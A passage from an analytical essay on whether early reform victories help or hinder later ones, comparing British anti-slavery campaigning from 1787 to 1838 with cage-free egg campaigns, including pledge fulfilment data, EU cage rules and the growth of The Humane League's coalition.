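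Heyrick's most direct evidence of lock-in is that people who had boycotted sugar in the 1790s went back to buying it once Parliament banned the slave trade, because they assumed slavery would soon end as well. She wanted them to resume the boycott, and believed that slavery would collapse within months if a tenth of the population gave up West Indian sugar.

Heyrick overestimated the boycott, which revived but did not make slavery collapse. She was more convincing about the planters, whose legislatures were already resisting even the mild programme of 1823. Her argument is weaker as a criticism of the committee of 1787. By 1824 the abolitionists had national fame, a law to their credit and thousands of experienced petitioners. Sharp's colleagues had none of these, and Heyrick gives little reason to think that demanding immediate emancipation would have won them.

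Most abolitionists did not follow her at first. Huzzey found that campaigners in Plymouth kept asking for amelioration through the 1820s, probably because it was the demand most of their neighbours would sign. The national society dropped the word "gradual" only in 1830, after Birmingham's women's society threatened to withhold its yearly donation.

### Emancipation, in two stages

Pressure to end slavery grew after 1830. A new group within the movement, the Agency Committee, paid lecturers to tour the country and demand immediate emancipation. In Jamaica, shortly after Christmas 1831, a strike organised by the Baptist deacon Samuel Sharpe turned into a rising that may have involved 60,000 people. The rebels killed 14 white people. Soldiers and militia killed around 200 rebels, and the courts executed over 300 more. White colonists then attacked missionaries and burned their chapels, which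 outraged British churchgoers. The rising also made gradual emancipation look dangerous, because slavery might end in war before it could be abolished by law.

The Reform Act of 1832 then abolished many of the small boroughs where a rich man could effectively buy a seat. In the election that followed, abolitionists asked candidates to pledge to support emancipation, and planters and their allies lost much of their strength. In 1833 abolitionists sent Parliament more petitions than ever.

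| Year | Demand | Petitions | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | End the British slave trade, or regulate it | over 100 | no firm total |
| 1792 | End the British slave trade | over 500 | over 400,000 |
| 1814 | Stop France from reviving its trade | 861 | about 755,000 |
| 1823 | Improve conditions and gradually end slavery | over 150 | no firm total |
| 1833 | Free all slaves immediately | over 5,000 | about 1.3 million |

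The 1833 campaign produced about six times as many petitions as the 1814 campaign but fewer than twice as many signatures, partly because individual congregations now sent their own petitions. About 187,000 women signed a single petition.

The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 freed about 800,000 people. It paid their owners £20 million, roughly 40% of the government's yearly spending, and paid the enslaved nothing. From August 1834 only children under six were fully free. Everyone else became an "apprentice" who owed their former owner up to 45 hours of unpaid work a week, for six years if they were field workers and four if they were not.

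Apprenticeship was another weak settlement that might have lasted, but this time the campaigners did not move on to other causes. They collected evidence of floggings and prison treadmills, petitioned again, and treated the arrangement as slavery under a new name. The colonial legislatures gave in and ended it for everyone on 1 August 1838, two years early for field workers. Perhaps the campaigners persisted, as they had not after 1807, because they had already told their supporters that they wanted complete freedom.

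### What carried over from the first victory

Many of the same people took part in successive campaigns. Jones reports that half of the men who called Sheffield's 1814 meeting against the French slave trade sat on the town's anti-slavery committee in 1823. The newspaper editor James Montgomery, one of the 1814 organisers, had worked on the 1792 petition. In Plymouth, Huzzey traced 45 men who called for anti-slavery meetings between 1814 and 1828, and found that everyone who signed the 1828 request had also signed the one in 1826.

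Campaigners in the 1820s also used much the same methods as Manchester had in 1787. They asked the mayor for a public meeting, passed resolutions, printed them in the newspapers and left the petition out for signature. *A Nation of Petitioners* dates the great increase in petitions to the Commons to the late 1820s, and names anti-slavery among the causes behind it. Parliamentary reform was another, so abolition was only one of the campaigns in which people learned to petition.

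Legal precedent also mattered, in a way the committee of 1787 had not planned. The committee had targeted the trade rather than slavery partly because Parliament's authority over the colonies was doubtful. But enforcing the ban led to the registers, which brought government officials into the plantations. The registers supported the case for amelioration, and when colonial legislatures obstructed that policy, Parliament had a reason to override them. This sequence is the strongest support for the stepping-stone claim in the British case, because each step would have been hard to reach without the one before.

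Anthis and Anthis (2017), in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, a case study written for animal advocates, conclude that small reforms are more likely to create momentum than complacency when campaigners present them as steps towards ending the whole institution and don't exaggerate what they do for the victims, and when the industry fails to carry them out fully. The history fits these conditions only in part. Colonial legislatures failed to carry out amelioration, and their failure helped the campaign. But before 1807 the committee had denied that the ban was a step towards anything further, and had promised that it would improve the lives of people already enslaved. That may help to explain the long pause that followed. Anthis and Anthis also advise campaigning for a reform that the public will accept but that still cuts deeply into the industry, such as the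 ban on the trade. On that view, the ban worked because it was much more than a cheap commitment.

Whether the first victory caused the second also depends on why slavery ended, which historians have disputed for eighty years. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up the trade and then slavery because the West Indian economy was declining and no longer served British industry. If so, the order of demands made little difference, since both would have ended anyway. Seymour Drescher replied that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it, and that mass petitioning did much to bring about abolition. If he is right, a first campaign that taught people to petition could well have helped the second. Discovering Bristol, however, credits the ban on the trade more to supporters inside Parliament than to the public.

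Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Moral Capital* (2006), asked why people acted when they did, since moral objections to slavery were much older than the campaign. He argued that the loss of the American colonies made opposition to slavery a way for British people to show their virtue. After 1807, that kind of national pride could have encouraged people to congratulate themselves, but it also let Heyrick accuse them of hypocrisy for lecturing France while they kept slaves of their own. Huzzey points out that a study of one town's petitioners cannot show how much economics, slave resistance or moral anxiety decided the votes in Parliament. The rising in Jamaica and the Reform Act were not steps in the abolitionists' sequence of demands, but they certainly affected the timing.

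### The same first step in the United States

The United States took the first step, banning the import of slaves, at almost the same time as Britain. Its constitution prevented Congress from doing so before 1808, and the ban took effect on the first day of that year. The number of enslaved people in the country then grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

The London committee had reasoned that without imports, owners would need their slaves to live longer and have more children, and that this would lead towards freedom. In the United States, the enslaved population grew through births both before and after the import ban, but this growth made slavery more secure. Owners in Virginia and Maryland had more enslaved people than they needed and could sell them to the new cotton plantations further south. Traders and migrating owners moved about a million people there.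 The ban, which abolitionists had wanted, helped keep prices high by protecting the sellers from foreign competition.

The comparison is imperfect because cotton made American slavery enormously profitable and American slaveholders had far more political power. They sat in Congress, and the Constitution gave their states extra seats by counting three-fifths of the enslaved population. West Indian planters had to rely on allies in a Parliament across the Atlantic, and the Reform Act removed many of those allies. Drescher (2010) describes Britain as the one nation that changed its position on slavery through deliberation, a process matched only in one small part of the northern United States. Elsewhere, the change usually resulted from violent conflicts that had begun for other reasons.

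The American ban also had no comparable mass campaign behind it. Many members of Congress voted for it because they feared revolts by newly arrived Africans or wanted to protect the value of slaves already in their states. When the ban passed, no national network of petitioners existed to take up the next demand, and several members who had voted for the ban would have opposed one.

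## Cage-free eggs, the first cycle of chicken campaigns

Campaigners against caged hens had to win the same promise from hundreds of food companies, whereas the British abolitionists had to persuade one legislature. Many of the companies set themselves a deadline of 2025, which has now passed, so we can compare what they promised with what they did.

Most of the world's laying hens live in battery cages, also called barren cages, which give each bird less than half a square foot. An enriched cage is roomier and contains a nest, perches and litter. In cage-free housing, hens move around a barn or a multi-level aviary, usually without going outdoors. Lock-in was most likely with enriched cages, because companies and lawmakers could have settled for them.

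### From college dining halls to McDonald's

The grocers Whole Foods, Wild Oats and Earth Fare made the first full national pledges in the United States in 2005, according to Mendez and Peacock (2023), *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*. These were niche retailers that probably had cage-free suppliers already. Soon afterwards, The Humane League began campaigning, first at college dining halls. Activists knocked on dormitory doors for signatures, got student governments to pass resolutions and asked graduates to withhold donations (Brulliard 2016, *How eggs became a victory for the animal welfare movement*).

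Large catering companies run many of these dining halls. Two of the largest, Sodexo and Aramark, agreed in 2012 and 2013 to buy cage-free shell eggs but left out liquid egg. In early 2015 both extended the pledge to all egg products by 2020, and their competitor Compass promised the same for its American business by 2019. Sodexo and Aramark moved from a partial pledge to a full one within about three years, which supports the stepping-stone claim on a small scale. Hundreds of other companies then pledged, most of them too quickly to have made a partial pledge first.

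McDonald's, the largest egg buyer in the United States, pledged to go cage-free about six months after Sodexo did. By August 2016 nearly 200 American companies, which together bought half of the country's eggs, had promised to do the same by 2025.

The groups usually approached a company privately and threatened a public campaign only if it refused. When talks with the warehouse grocer Costco failed in 2015, a coalition turned to protests, newspaper advertisements, petitions, shareholder pressure and undercover footage from a supplier. Costco made a cage-free pledge that December, and by September 2018 89% of the shell eggs it sold in the United States were cage-free. Few companies held out as long as Costco. In Mendez and Peacock's data, which run to 2018, the highest number of pledges in any country was 416, and the highest number of pressure campaigns was 89.

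The campaigns probably caused many of the pledges. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* reports that the charity evaluator Founders Pledge found that large companies often announced pledges just after a campaign had targeted them, and that pledges stopped when campaigning paused. By 2016, though, the movement had so much momentum that Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal grants, wondered whether the group's new cage-free grants had been "superfluous".

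### Why the promise was cheap

A company that pledged in 2015 or 2016 had nine or ten years before anyone could say it had failed. The executives who signed could reasonably expect to have changed jobs by then.

The largest expense also fell on egg farmers rather than on the restaurants and grocers that campaigners targeted. Farmers had to rebuild their barns, at an estimated $30 to $40 per hen. Saulius Šimčikas, in Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, puts the cost for the whole American industry at around $7 billion. Farmers would try to recover this from the companies, but it looked small when spread over billions of eggs. Activists cited studies that found an extra production cost of 12 to 15 cents a dozen, while an industry-backed study put the increase at 36%.

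About 10% of American hens were already cage-free at the end of 2014, so the first companies to pledge could buy from existing suppliers. This would have become harder as more companies competed for the same eggs.

In surveys that Faunalytics collected, 87% of shoppers at a large American grocery chain said they would support a cage-free pledge by their store, but in another study 55% of consumers would not pay anything extra for cage-free eggs. A grocer could therefore win approval with a pledge in 2016 and put off dealing with the price. Chad Gregory, president of United Egg Producers, the main egg industry group, warned that year that farmers would not be ready by 2025. In a later survey, 31 producers predicted on average that 43% of eggs would be cage-free in 2025, which was almost exactly right.

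### What companies had done by the deadline

The figures below for the national flock come from the US Department of Agriculture's *Egg Markets Overview* (2026). All but the last are year-end figures.

| Date | Caged hens (millions) | Cage-free hens (millions) | Cage-free share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 265.5 | 28.3 | 9.6% |
| 2015 | 256.1 | 37.3 | 12.7% |
| 2018 | 276.1 | 59.9 | 17.8% |
| 2020 | 235.5 | 91.7 | 28.0% |
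| 2022 | 211.7 | 106.0 | 33.4% |
| 2024 | 190.7 | 120.2 | 38.7% |
| 2025 | 166.0 | 140.5 | 45.8% |
| March 2026 | 169.4 | 146.4 | 46.4% |

By August 2026 the cage-free share was almost 48%, or 150.7 million hens (Videnova, 2026, *US egg producers squeezed between cheap eggs and costly corn*). This is a large change in a decade, but less than the companies promised. Šimčikas calculated that keeping every American pledge would require 210 to 270 million cage-free hens.

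The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups, found that companies worldwide had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by 2024 (Sarfas, 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). The largest group of pledges, more than 1,000, fell due in 2025. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled only 64% of all pledges due by the end of 2025, Faunalytics reports. That figure includes the older pledges, so the rate for those due in 2025 must be lower. These percentages count companies rather than hens, so a small hotel group's pledge counts as much as a supermarket chain's.

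Kroger, one of the largest American grocers, missed its 2025 cage-free deadline (Humane World for Animals, *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*). Among food manufacturers, Hershey and Campbell's have switched completely, while Land O'Lakes, Flowers Foods and HP Hood have removed their policies, according to a Humane League assessment (Ohlemeier, 2026, *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*). In China, most companies that promised cage-free eggs by 2025 have not delivered (Mukha, 2026, *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China*). Cage-free supply is much more limited there, and local buyers may care little about a global pledge signed in Paris or Chicago.

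Companies that missed the deadline often blame bird flu, which has killed tens of millions of American hens and made eggs scarce and expensive. The disease has had mixed effects on the switch to cage-free eggs. After the 2014 and 2015 outbreak killed 12% of the laying flock, the price gap between ordinary and cage-free eggs narrowed, and some farmers who had to replace their hens may have taken the chance to build cage-free barns. In the first three months of 2026, bird flu killed 7.8% of caged hens but only 1.8% of non-organic cage-free hens.

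Losses like these raise the cage-free share even when no farmer converts a barn. The share rose by about 7 points during 2025, but it would have risen only about half as much if the number of caged hens had stayed the same. Some of the caged hens lost that year died of flu and others were replaced by cage-free flocks, but the totals do not separate the two.

The shortage excuse has become much weaker this year. Agri-Pulse (2026) reports that retail egg prices fell from $5.90 to $2.50 a dozen in the year to early 2026. Analysts quoted by Videnova think farmers have built more cage-free housing than demand supports. Cage-free eggs have been selling at less than their usual premium, and some producers pack them as conventional eggs to recover a little money. So farmers invested because companies promised to buy, and some companies then didn't. That could make farmers slower to invest for later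 welfare pledges, including the one on meat chickens that the same campaigners are now pursuing.

### Whether pledges move hens

Company pledges, new laws, bird flu and changing tastes could all have moved hens out of cages. Mendez and Peacock tried to separate these causes using data on 44 countries from 2006 to 2018. For each country and year, they recorded the share of hens in cage-free housing, the running total of pledges, whether a law against cages was in force, and the number of birds killed by flu. Their main estimate compares each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as consumers' wealth, should not distort it. They also controlled for trends common to all countries.

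Each additional pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living cage-free (95% confidence interval: 0.01 to 0.06). For example, Canadian food businesses made 16 new pledges in 2017, which implies a rise of 0.56 percentage points, or nearly 147,000 hens.

The causation might also run the other way, if companies pledge once cage-free eggs are becoming easy to buy. Mendez and Peacock tested for this by using pressure campaigns as an outside push that raises the number of pledges, and they found no sign of it. This test works only if campaigns affect hens solely through pledges, which is doubtful where the same groups were also lobbying for laws, or filming inside farms and changing what shoppers wanted. Growing public concern within a country could also have produced both the pledges and the new barns. Mendez and Peacock registered their plan in advance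 and say they have moderate confidence in the result. They designed the study while working for The Humane League's research arm.

The average also fits some countries badly. The United States had about 413 pledges by the end of 2018, which at 0.035 points each would add up to more than 14 points, but the actual rise between 2012 and 2018 was about 8 points. This multiplication is crude because the model isn't linear, but counting every pledge equally probably overstates the effect of the small ones. A separate model of the American market, which Mendez and Peacock cite, estimates that pledges added between 2.1 and 10 points from 2005 to 2018. Most deadlines were still years away at that time, so both studies mainly measure how farmers prepared for the pledges and give little evidence of whether companies kept them.

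Šimčikas studied cost-effectiveness instead, estimating that campaigns between 2005 and 2018 affected 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar, counting both laying hens and meat chickens. The range is his 90% confidence interval, and several of the numbers behind it are educated guesses.

Cage-free pledges covered about 300 million hens at any given time that would otherwise have stayed in cages. If companies keep two-thirds of their promises and each promise makes a difference for 15 years, campaigners have improved 3 billion years of hen life, or about 50 years for each dollar of the roughly $60 million they spent. Šimčikas used wide ranges: 48% to 84% for follow-through, 4 to 36 years for the duration, and $36 million to $84 million for the cost.

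The duration is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on when hens would have left their cages anyway. Follow-through is easier to check now. Šimčikas thought 18% to 26% of American eggs would have been cage-free without campaigns. If that is right, the 2026 flock contains roughly 70 to 90 million cage-free hens beyond that baseline, out of the 160 to 210 million that the American pledges should have added. That is between a third and three-fifths, towards the lower end of the 33% to 85% he predicted for the United States. Some of those hens are cage-free because of state laws that he did not count.

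His cost figure leaves out the $25.7 million that supporters spent on three ballot measures and the future cost of enforcement. Compassion in World Farming assumes that winning a pledge is half the work and making the company keep it is the other half. The campaigns would still look cheap at double the cost. However, counting years of life "affected" doesn't measure how much better those years were, and he deliberately left out indirect effects, including whether a cage-free pledge makes the next reform easier or harder.

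### Enriched cages in Europe

In 1999 the European Union adopted a directive that banned barren cages from 2012 but allowed enriched ones. Enriched cages had to give each hen at least 750 square centimetres, about a fifth more than a sheet of A4 paper. Producers had 13 years to replace their equipment, and many bought new cages. In the first years after the ban took effect, more than half of the EU's hens lived in enriched cages.

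Campaigners then had to ask farmers to scrap housing they had recently installed to obey the law. Compassion in World Farming launched a petition against all farm cages in 2018, and nearly 1.4 million Europeans signed. In 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It missed the deadline, and the petition's organisers sued. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by not publishing a new timetable, as Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026) reports. The ruling requires a timetable but does not ban cages.

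A draft law had leaked two weeks earlier. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports that new and refurbished egg farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, and existing ones would have 12 years to convert. If the law took effect in 2028, the last enriched cages would disappear in 2040, 28 years after the ban on barren cages took effect. Campaigners welcomed the proposal but called the transition "far too long". The Commission plans to present the law on 9 December, and the terms may change before then.

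The delay supports a moderate version of the lock-in claim. The Commission estimates that the draft would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg, a third of which comes from ending the killing of male chicks. Such a small increase can hardly explain a 12-year wait, so the likelier reason is the money already spent on cages.

But the enriched cage did not stop reform altogether. By 2025 only 34.5% of EU hens, about 135 million, still lived in one. The rest were cage-free, a much higher share than in the United States, where no federal law had required a halfway step. Europe was ahead before 2012, so this doesn't mean the halfway step helped. Countries that went further on their own make a better comparison. Switzerland, outside the EU, banned all cages in 1992. Germany set stricter rules than the directive, and by 2019 more than 90% of its hens were cage-free. Both countries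 had unusually sympathetic publics and governments, but they at least show that producers could do without the enriched cage.

### The American deal that failed

The United States nearly adopted the European approach. In July 2011 the Humane Society of the United States and United Egg Producers, which had recently fought over a California ballot measure, agreed to lobby Congress together. Their bill would have phased out barren cages over 15 to 18 years and made enriched cages, with nearly twice the space per bird, the national minimum. Producers wanted one national rule instead of a different one in every state. In return, the Humane Society suspended its ballot measure campaigns in Washington and Oregon.

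Some animal groups opposed the bill because it would write cages into federal law. The beef and pork lobbies opposed it because they feared that if Congress regulated henhouses, it would regulate their farms next. Congress left the measure out of the farm bill it passed in early 2014, and the two sides let their agreement lapse. Sodexo made its full cage-free pledge a year later.

The bill would probably have delayed cage-free housing if it had passed. It would have overridden state laws on hen housing, including the bans that several states later adopted, and farmers would have spent the following decade buying enriched cages. Food companies were open to enriched cages, and as late as March 2015 a coalition backed by McDonald's and General Mills published a report that largely endorsed them. Bollard thought that, without the campaigns, these companies would have been about as likely to move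 to enriched cages as to keep the barren ones.

But the bill's failure did not by itself produce the cage-free pledges. New funding, the bird flu outbreak and the success with the caterers all came at around the same time, and companies could have promised to buy cage-free eggs even under a federal enriched-cage law, as many did in Europe. Some 160 million American hens still live in cages, and no federal law requires those cages to be any better than barren. Had the bill passed, all of these hens would have had enriched cages by about 2030.

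### California's two votes

The two organisations had fought over Proposition 2, which Californians approved in 2008. It required that hens have room to lie down, stand up, extend their limbs and turn around, but did not mention cages. United Egg Producers spent $10 million trying to defeat it. Some farmers then complied by installing enriched cages, and campaigners had to return to the voters. Proposition 12, passed in 2018, set a minimum of one square foot per hen from 2020 and banned cages from the end of 2021. It also covered eggs from other states.

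Critics could fairly call this a lost decade. The Humane Farming Association, an animal charity, opposed Proposition 12 because it allowed cages for several years after Proposition 2 was supposed to end them.

Even so, California moved from a weak rule to a strong one much faster than the EU has, perhaps partly because of the wording of Proposition 2. The European directive gave exact dimensions for a legal cage, so farmers could buy one with confidence. Nobody knew exactly what the Californian law allowed. Such vagueness is usually a weakness in a demand, but here it made investing in improved cages riskier. Many people in the industry expected the law to push farmers into cage-free housing, and Šimčikas notes that this expectation may have made companies such as McDonald's less reluctant to pledge.

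Laws and pledges then seem to have reinforced each other. Massachusetts voted on a similar measure in 2016, after the wave of corporate pledges, and the egg industry did not fight it. This fits Coman-Hidy's account of pledges. Ten states now ban battery cages or restrict the sale of eggs from caged hens.

### Whether cage-free eggs make egg farming acceptable

Some activists and small farmers think the campaigns betrayed the hens. A cage-free hen can spread her wings, perch and forage, but she usually lives in a crowded barn, and the farmer still kills her when she lays too few eggs. Francione goes further, objecting that such campaigns make eggs seem morally acceptable to shoppers. Egg producers also criticized the campaigns, but in defense of cages. Gregory told Brulliard that cage-free housing was not better for hens, citing the industry-backed study, which had found more deaths and worse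 air in aviaries than in enriched cages.

Campaigners replied that the farmers in that study had no experience with aviaries, and cited European research that found lower mortality and better welfare in cage-free systems. Paul Shapiro of the Humane Society called the change "a substantial incremental improvement". These replies answer the claim that hens gain nothing, but not Francione's objection, because he could accept that the hens are better off and still think the campaign does harm.

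If he were right about shoppers, we might expect Americans to eat more eggs as cage-free eggs became more common. But according to Videnova, the supply of eggs per person was 8.8% lower in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2019. Bird flu and high prices explain at least some of the drop, so it is weak evidence against him. Pledges may also get too little attention to change many people's minds either way. In one survey that Faunalytics cites, 56% of people who buy eggs did not know whether their own grocery store had made a cage-free pledge.

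## What early wins gave the campaigning groups

Winning cage-free pledges could have strengthened the campaigning groups even if few shoppers noticed the pledges. This version of the stepping-stone claim is easier to test than one about attitudes, because an outsider can count a group's staff, income, trained negotiators, allies and files on target companies. The credibility of a group's threats is harder to measure, but one sign is how often companies give in before a campaign starts.

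### The Humane League's growth

Until early 2015, The Humane League had two part-time staff on corporate campaigns, who won two to four pledges a year, according to Open Philanthropy. The charity then put four full-time staff on the work and won about 35 pledges in a year, many from small companies. In February 2016 it employed 27 people. The Humane League (2017) reported 55 employees the following year, across the United States, Mexico, Britain and Japan.

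It also built reusable tools. Campaign websites had taken about a week each to make, but in 2017 the charity designed templates, for campaigns on cages and on meat chickens, that staff could fill in within ten minutes. When a company gave in, staff could redirect the site's visitors to the next target. The charity gave its database of American food companies to Mercy For Animals. It gave another group, Balanced, all its research on Aramark and Aramark's clients, probably hundreds of hours of work.

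Companies began to concede sooner. In December 2015 the Mexican baker Grupo Bimbo announced a cage-free timeline the day before The Humane League planned to launch a campaign against it. Ten days later, three coffee and bagel chains with the same owner did the same. Sodexo, which had already given in, asked the charity how to avoid such campaigns in future. These stories come from The Humane League's staff, although Open Philanthropy confirmed the campaigners' general account with senior executives at two large companies. A believable threat saves campaigners a great deal of money, because persuading a company that gives in early takes a few meetings instead of weeks of protests.

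### The Open Wing Alliance

The Humane League founded the Open Wing Alliance in 2016 to spread its methods abroad. Alexandria Beck, who directed the alliance, said in a 2019 talk that it recruits existing local groups instead of opening branches, because those groups already have volunteers and know their country. Members choose their own tactics but agree on a goal and strategy. They receive training, a 50-page campaign manual and sometimes a grant.

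The Open Wing Alliance grew from 40 member groups in 2017 to 70 in 57 countries by 2019. By mid-2025 it had 96 groups in 68 countries, according to *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The Humane League's *What the Open Wing Alliance Made Possible in 2025* lists only 82 groups, in 72 countries, and does not explain the drop. Those groups employ more than 525 people on chicken campaigns. Open Philanthropy reports that by 2024 the alliance had won over 2,500 cage-free pledges and over 600 pledges on meat chickens.

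Some of these pledges covered a company's operations worldwide. At the alliance's first summit, in February 2017, members launched a joint campaign against the food manufacturer General Mills, which made a global cage-free pledge two weeks later. Kellogg's and Mondelez then made global pledges when the alliance threatened to campaign against them too.

Once a multinational has made a pledge in some countries, groups elsewhere can ask a manager in Bangkok or Istanbul why the local branch isn't following the same policy. This is easier than persuading the manager to adopt an unfamiliar standard. Subway, for example, had promised to go cage-free in the Americas and Europe. Groups in Asia cited this promise while negotiating with its local managers or protesting against them, and in 2019 Subway extended it to seven Asian countries.

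The campaign at the French retailer Carrefour followed the same process over a longer period. In September 2016 Aaron Ross of The Humane League told Carrefour executives that the alliance would send protesters in chicken costumes to its stores if it kept buying caged eggs. The two sides could not agree on a deadline that day, but within months Carrefour promised to go cage-free in France, and the other leading French retailers followed. A Turkish member group later worked with Carrefour's French offices to win a pledge from CarrefourSA, Turkey's fifth-largest retailer. Carrefour's branch in Taiwan became the first supermarket in Asia to make a cage-free pledge. Ross calls this a "beautiful feedback loop", because global pledges help local groups win national ones, and national ones strengthen the case for the next global pledge.

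The method has limits. In India, small farms and informal markets sell many of the eggs, so a few large buyers cannot change the industry. In some countries, laws or social norms rule out public protest. A global pledge is also much less useful as an example if the company isn't keeping it, as is common in China.

### Whether the wins or the grants came first

Large grants might explain this growth better than early wins do. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave The Humane League $1 million each for American cage-free campaigns, campaigns abroad, and general support. The table uses the charity's tax filings, from ProPublica's *The Humane League*. The spending figures are estimates based on the share spent on wages.

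| Year | Income ($ millions) | Spending ($ millions) | Staff wages ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 2014 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 2015 | 1.34 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 2016 | 6.58 | 1.97 | 0.84 |
| 2017 | 7.09 | 4.16 | 1.77 |
| 2018 | 14.52 | 7.19 | 2.90 |

The Humane League's spending grew by about two-thirds in 2015 and then more than doubled in each of the next two years. Its income rose almost fivefold in 2016, but this overstates the change because the charity records a grant in the year the funder awards it, even if the money is for later years. Its total wage bill almost quadrupled in 2015, before the first of the three grants, though some of this may have been better pay for existing staff. So the charity was already growing quickly, and the grants let it grow faster.

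If wins build a group's capacity, its staff and donations should rise after its victories, even without a large new funder. If growth comes from grants instead, it should begin with the grant, and groups that receive money before winning anything should do about as well as groups with a record of success.

The early pledges came before the large grants and helped attract them. Open Philanthropy cited The Humane League's record as a reason for funding it. Bollard again doubted that the grants were needed, writing in Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* that much or all of the later success "may have been inevitable" once campaigners had won the first pledges.

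But about 35 victories in a year had not brought in enough money by themselves. Coman-Hidy told Open Philanthropy that he had exhausted the small pool of donors interested in corporate campaigns. About a third of the charity's budget was reserved for online advertising, and donors expected another third to stay with their local office. Solving the shortage took a new funder that had already decided to work on farm animals and was looking for projects. The charity had also hired its full-time campaigners before it won most of its 2015 pledges, so the hiring contributed to the wins at least as much as it resulted from them.

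Latvia is a small test of what money can do without earlier wins. In May 2017 the alliance gave $20,000 to the group Dzīvnieku brīvība, which used it to hire a full-time campaigner. The group had worked on other animal issues but had only recently taken up cage-free campaigns. By 2025 the grocer Maxima Latvia had gone fully cage-free, and the group used that example to get a stronger pledge from Lidl Latvia, which had gone only partway. A grant can therefore create a working campaign, although this one came with training from people who had learned by winning elsewhere. That training may matter a lot, since Open Philanthropy says inexperienced groups "often struggle" to run corporate campaigns well.

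An early win can also fail to bring other companies along. Burger King promised to go cage-free in April 2012. The next month McDonald's promised to stop buying pork from pigs bred in gestation crates, cages too narrow for a sow to turn around in. Campaigners turned to gestation crates and won similar promises from more than 60 companies. No other major food company made a full cage-free pledge until campaigners returned to eggs in late 2014, though the pork campaign had given campaigners contacts that they then used for eggs.

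Open Philanthropy also commissioned a longer history from Shane Hamilton of the University of York, which begins with the anti-cruelty societies of the early nineteenth century. According to Coefficient Giving's summary, the important change came in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some advocates turned to focused campaigns with measurable goals. Ross, one of those advocates, concluded that "smashing a window was not going to stop factory farming". In the early 2000s, new donors began paying for professional staff. If Hamilton is right, philanthropic money was already important over a decade before the 2016 grants.

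The food industry had also become easier to pressure. The four largest American food retailers increased their share of the market from 13% in 1990 to 33%, so a single pledge now covered many more hens. Campaigners did not cause this change. The funder commissioned this history of its own field and so had an interest in a flattering result, but these findings reduce the credit due to its 2016 grants.

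The evidence fits a cycle in which a few early wins persuaded a funder to pay for campaigns that won many more. It doesn't show that the early wins had to be easy. A harder win might have impressed the funder even more, though the charity had only two part-time campaigners and may not have been able to achieve one.

### The cost of old pledges

The long deadlines that made egg pledges cheap for companies also spared campaigners work at first. Most of the pledges didn't need checking for years, so The Humane League was free to begin its meat-chicken campaign in September 2016, while companies were still signing egg pledges. Much of the checking came due in 2025.

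In a 2019 talk, for example, Beck celebrated a new global pledge by the hotel chain Best Western as a victory for more than five million hens. In 2025, members of the alliance were still protesting outside its hotels because it had not reported its progress. The company then reported that about 70% of its eggs were cage-free.

Bollard and Buckland (2025) report in *Crunch time for cage-free* that over 2,700 companies had pledged by mid-2025 and over 1,400 had delivered. That left about 1,300 unfinished pledges, or two to three for each of the alliance's 525 chicken campaigners. Bollard and Buckland list the movement's main priorities as making the largest American and European laggards comply, extending progress abroad (starting with multinationals that had already pledged), and protecting the gains in law. The Humane League estimates that it has spent about 50 cents per hen spared from a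 cage, and warns that the cost may rise as more of the work becomes enforcement.

Enforcement can also take little effort. A company that has made a promise may be easier to embarrass than one that hasn't. The German retailer REWE, for example, had stopped reporting on its pledge. Eleven days after the alliance named it in a public report, REWE reinstated the pledge and said it was 83% of the way to meeting it.

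Campaigners cannot simply ignore broken promises, because their threats work only if companies expect the campaigns to resume. Walmart was the first big retailer to retreat from its 2025 target. Albertsons and Marriott quietly removed their promises to reach 100%. If these companies suffer little for retreating, others will learn that they can sign the next pledge without keeping it. The groups may therefore have to punish some lapses even when their staff could help more animals by working on something new.

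Large grants also left some groups dependent on one funder. Bollard has estimated that his organisation supplies about a quarter of the world's spending on farm animal advocacy, and has said that groups which get most of their money from it are often nervous about planning for growth. In January 2025 it recommended $10 million for The Humane League (Good Ventures, *The Humane League*, 2025), whose total income that year was $22.1 million (990 Finder, *The Humane League*). Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of this money, has already stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, which left some projects in those areas without secure support.

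Funders can also influence which demand comes next. Open Philanthropy's first grant to The Humane League paid only for cage-free campaigns, so the charity could not have used it to ask companies to sell fewer eggs. Later grants were more flexible, and the 2025 one covers meat chickens too. Opponents have also noticed where the money comes from. Farmers Weekly's *Silicon Valley cash shapes UK animal welfare agenda* reports warnings from former British farming ministers that foreign funding could give charities more leverage than government departments.

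Bollard was asked whether campaigners were preparing a new generation of demands to follow the egg and meat-chicken campaigns. He said he hoped so one day but thought it was "a long way away". Of the five priorities he listed, three were about making companies carry out existing pledges and two were about getting more companies to sign them. This gives some support to the lock-in claim, since following up old victories takes time that campaigners could spend on harder demands. But Bollard's reason was that the existing campaigns still had so much scope, so he may see them as the best use of the money rather than as something the groups are stuck with.

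### What a new demand inherits

Campaigners carry skills and contacts from one demand to the next. Beck began by campaigning for cage-free eggs in her university's dining halls and went on to run a global coalition. Ross now has a friendly relationship with Carrefour, which told the alliance it planned to switch to cage-free quail eggs, though the alliance had never asked for this. The threat of a campaign carries over too. According to The Humane League, Compass matched Aramark's promise on meat chickens simply to avoid being targeted itself.

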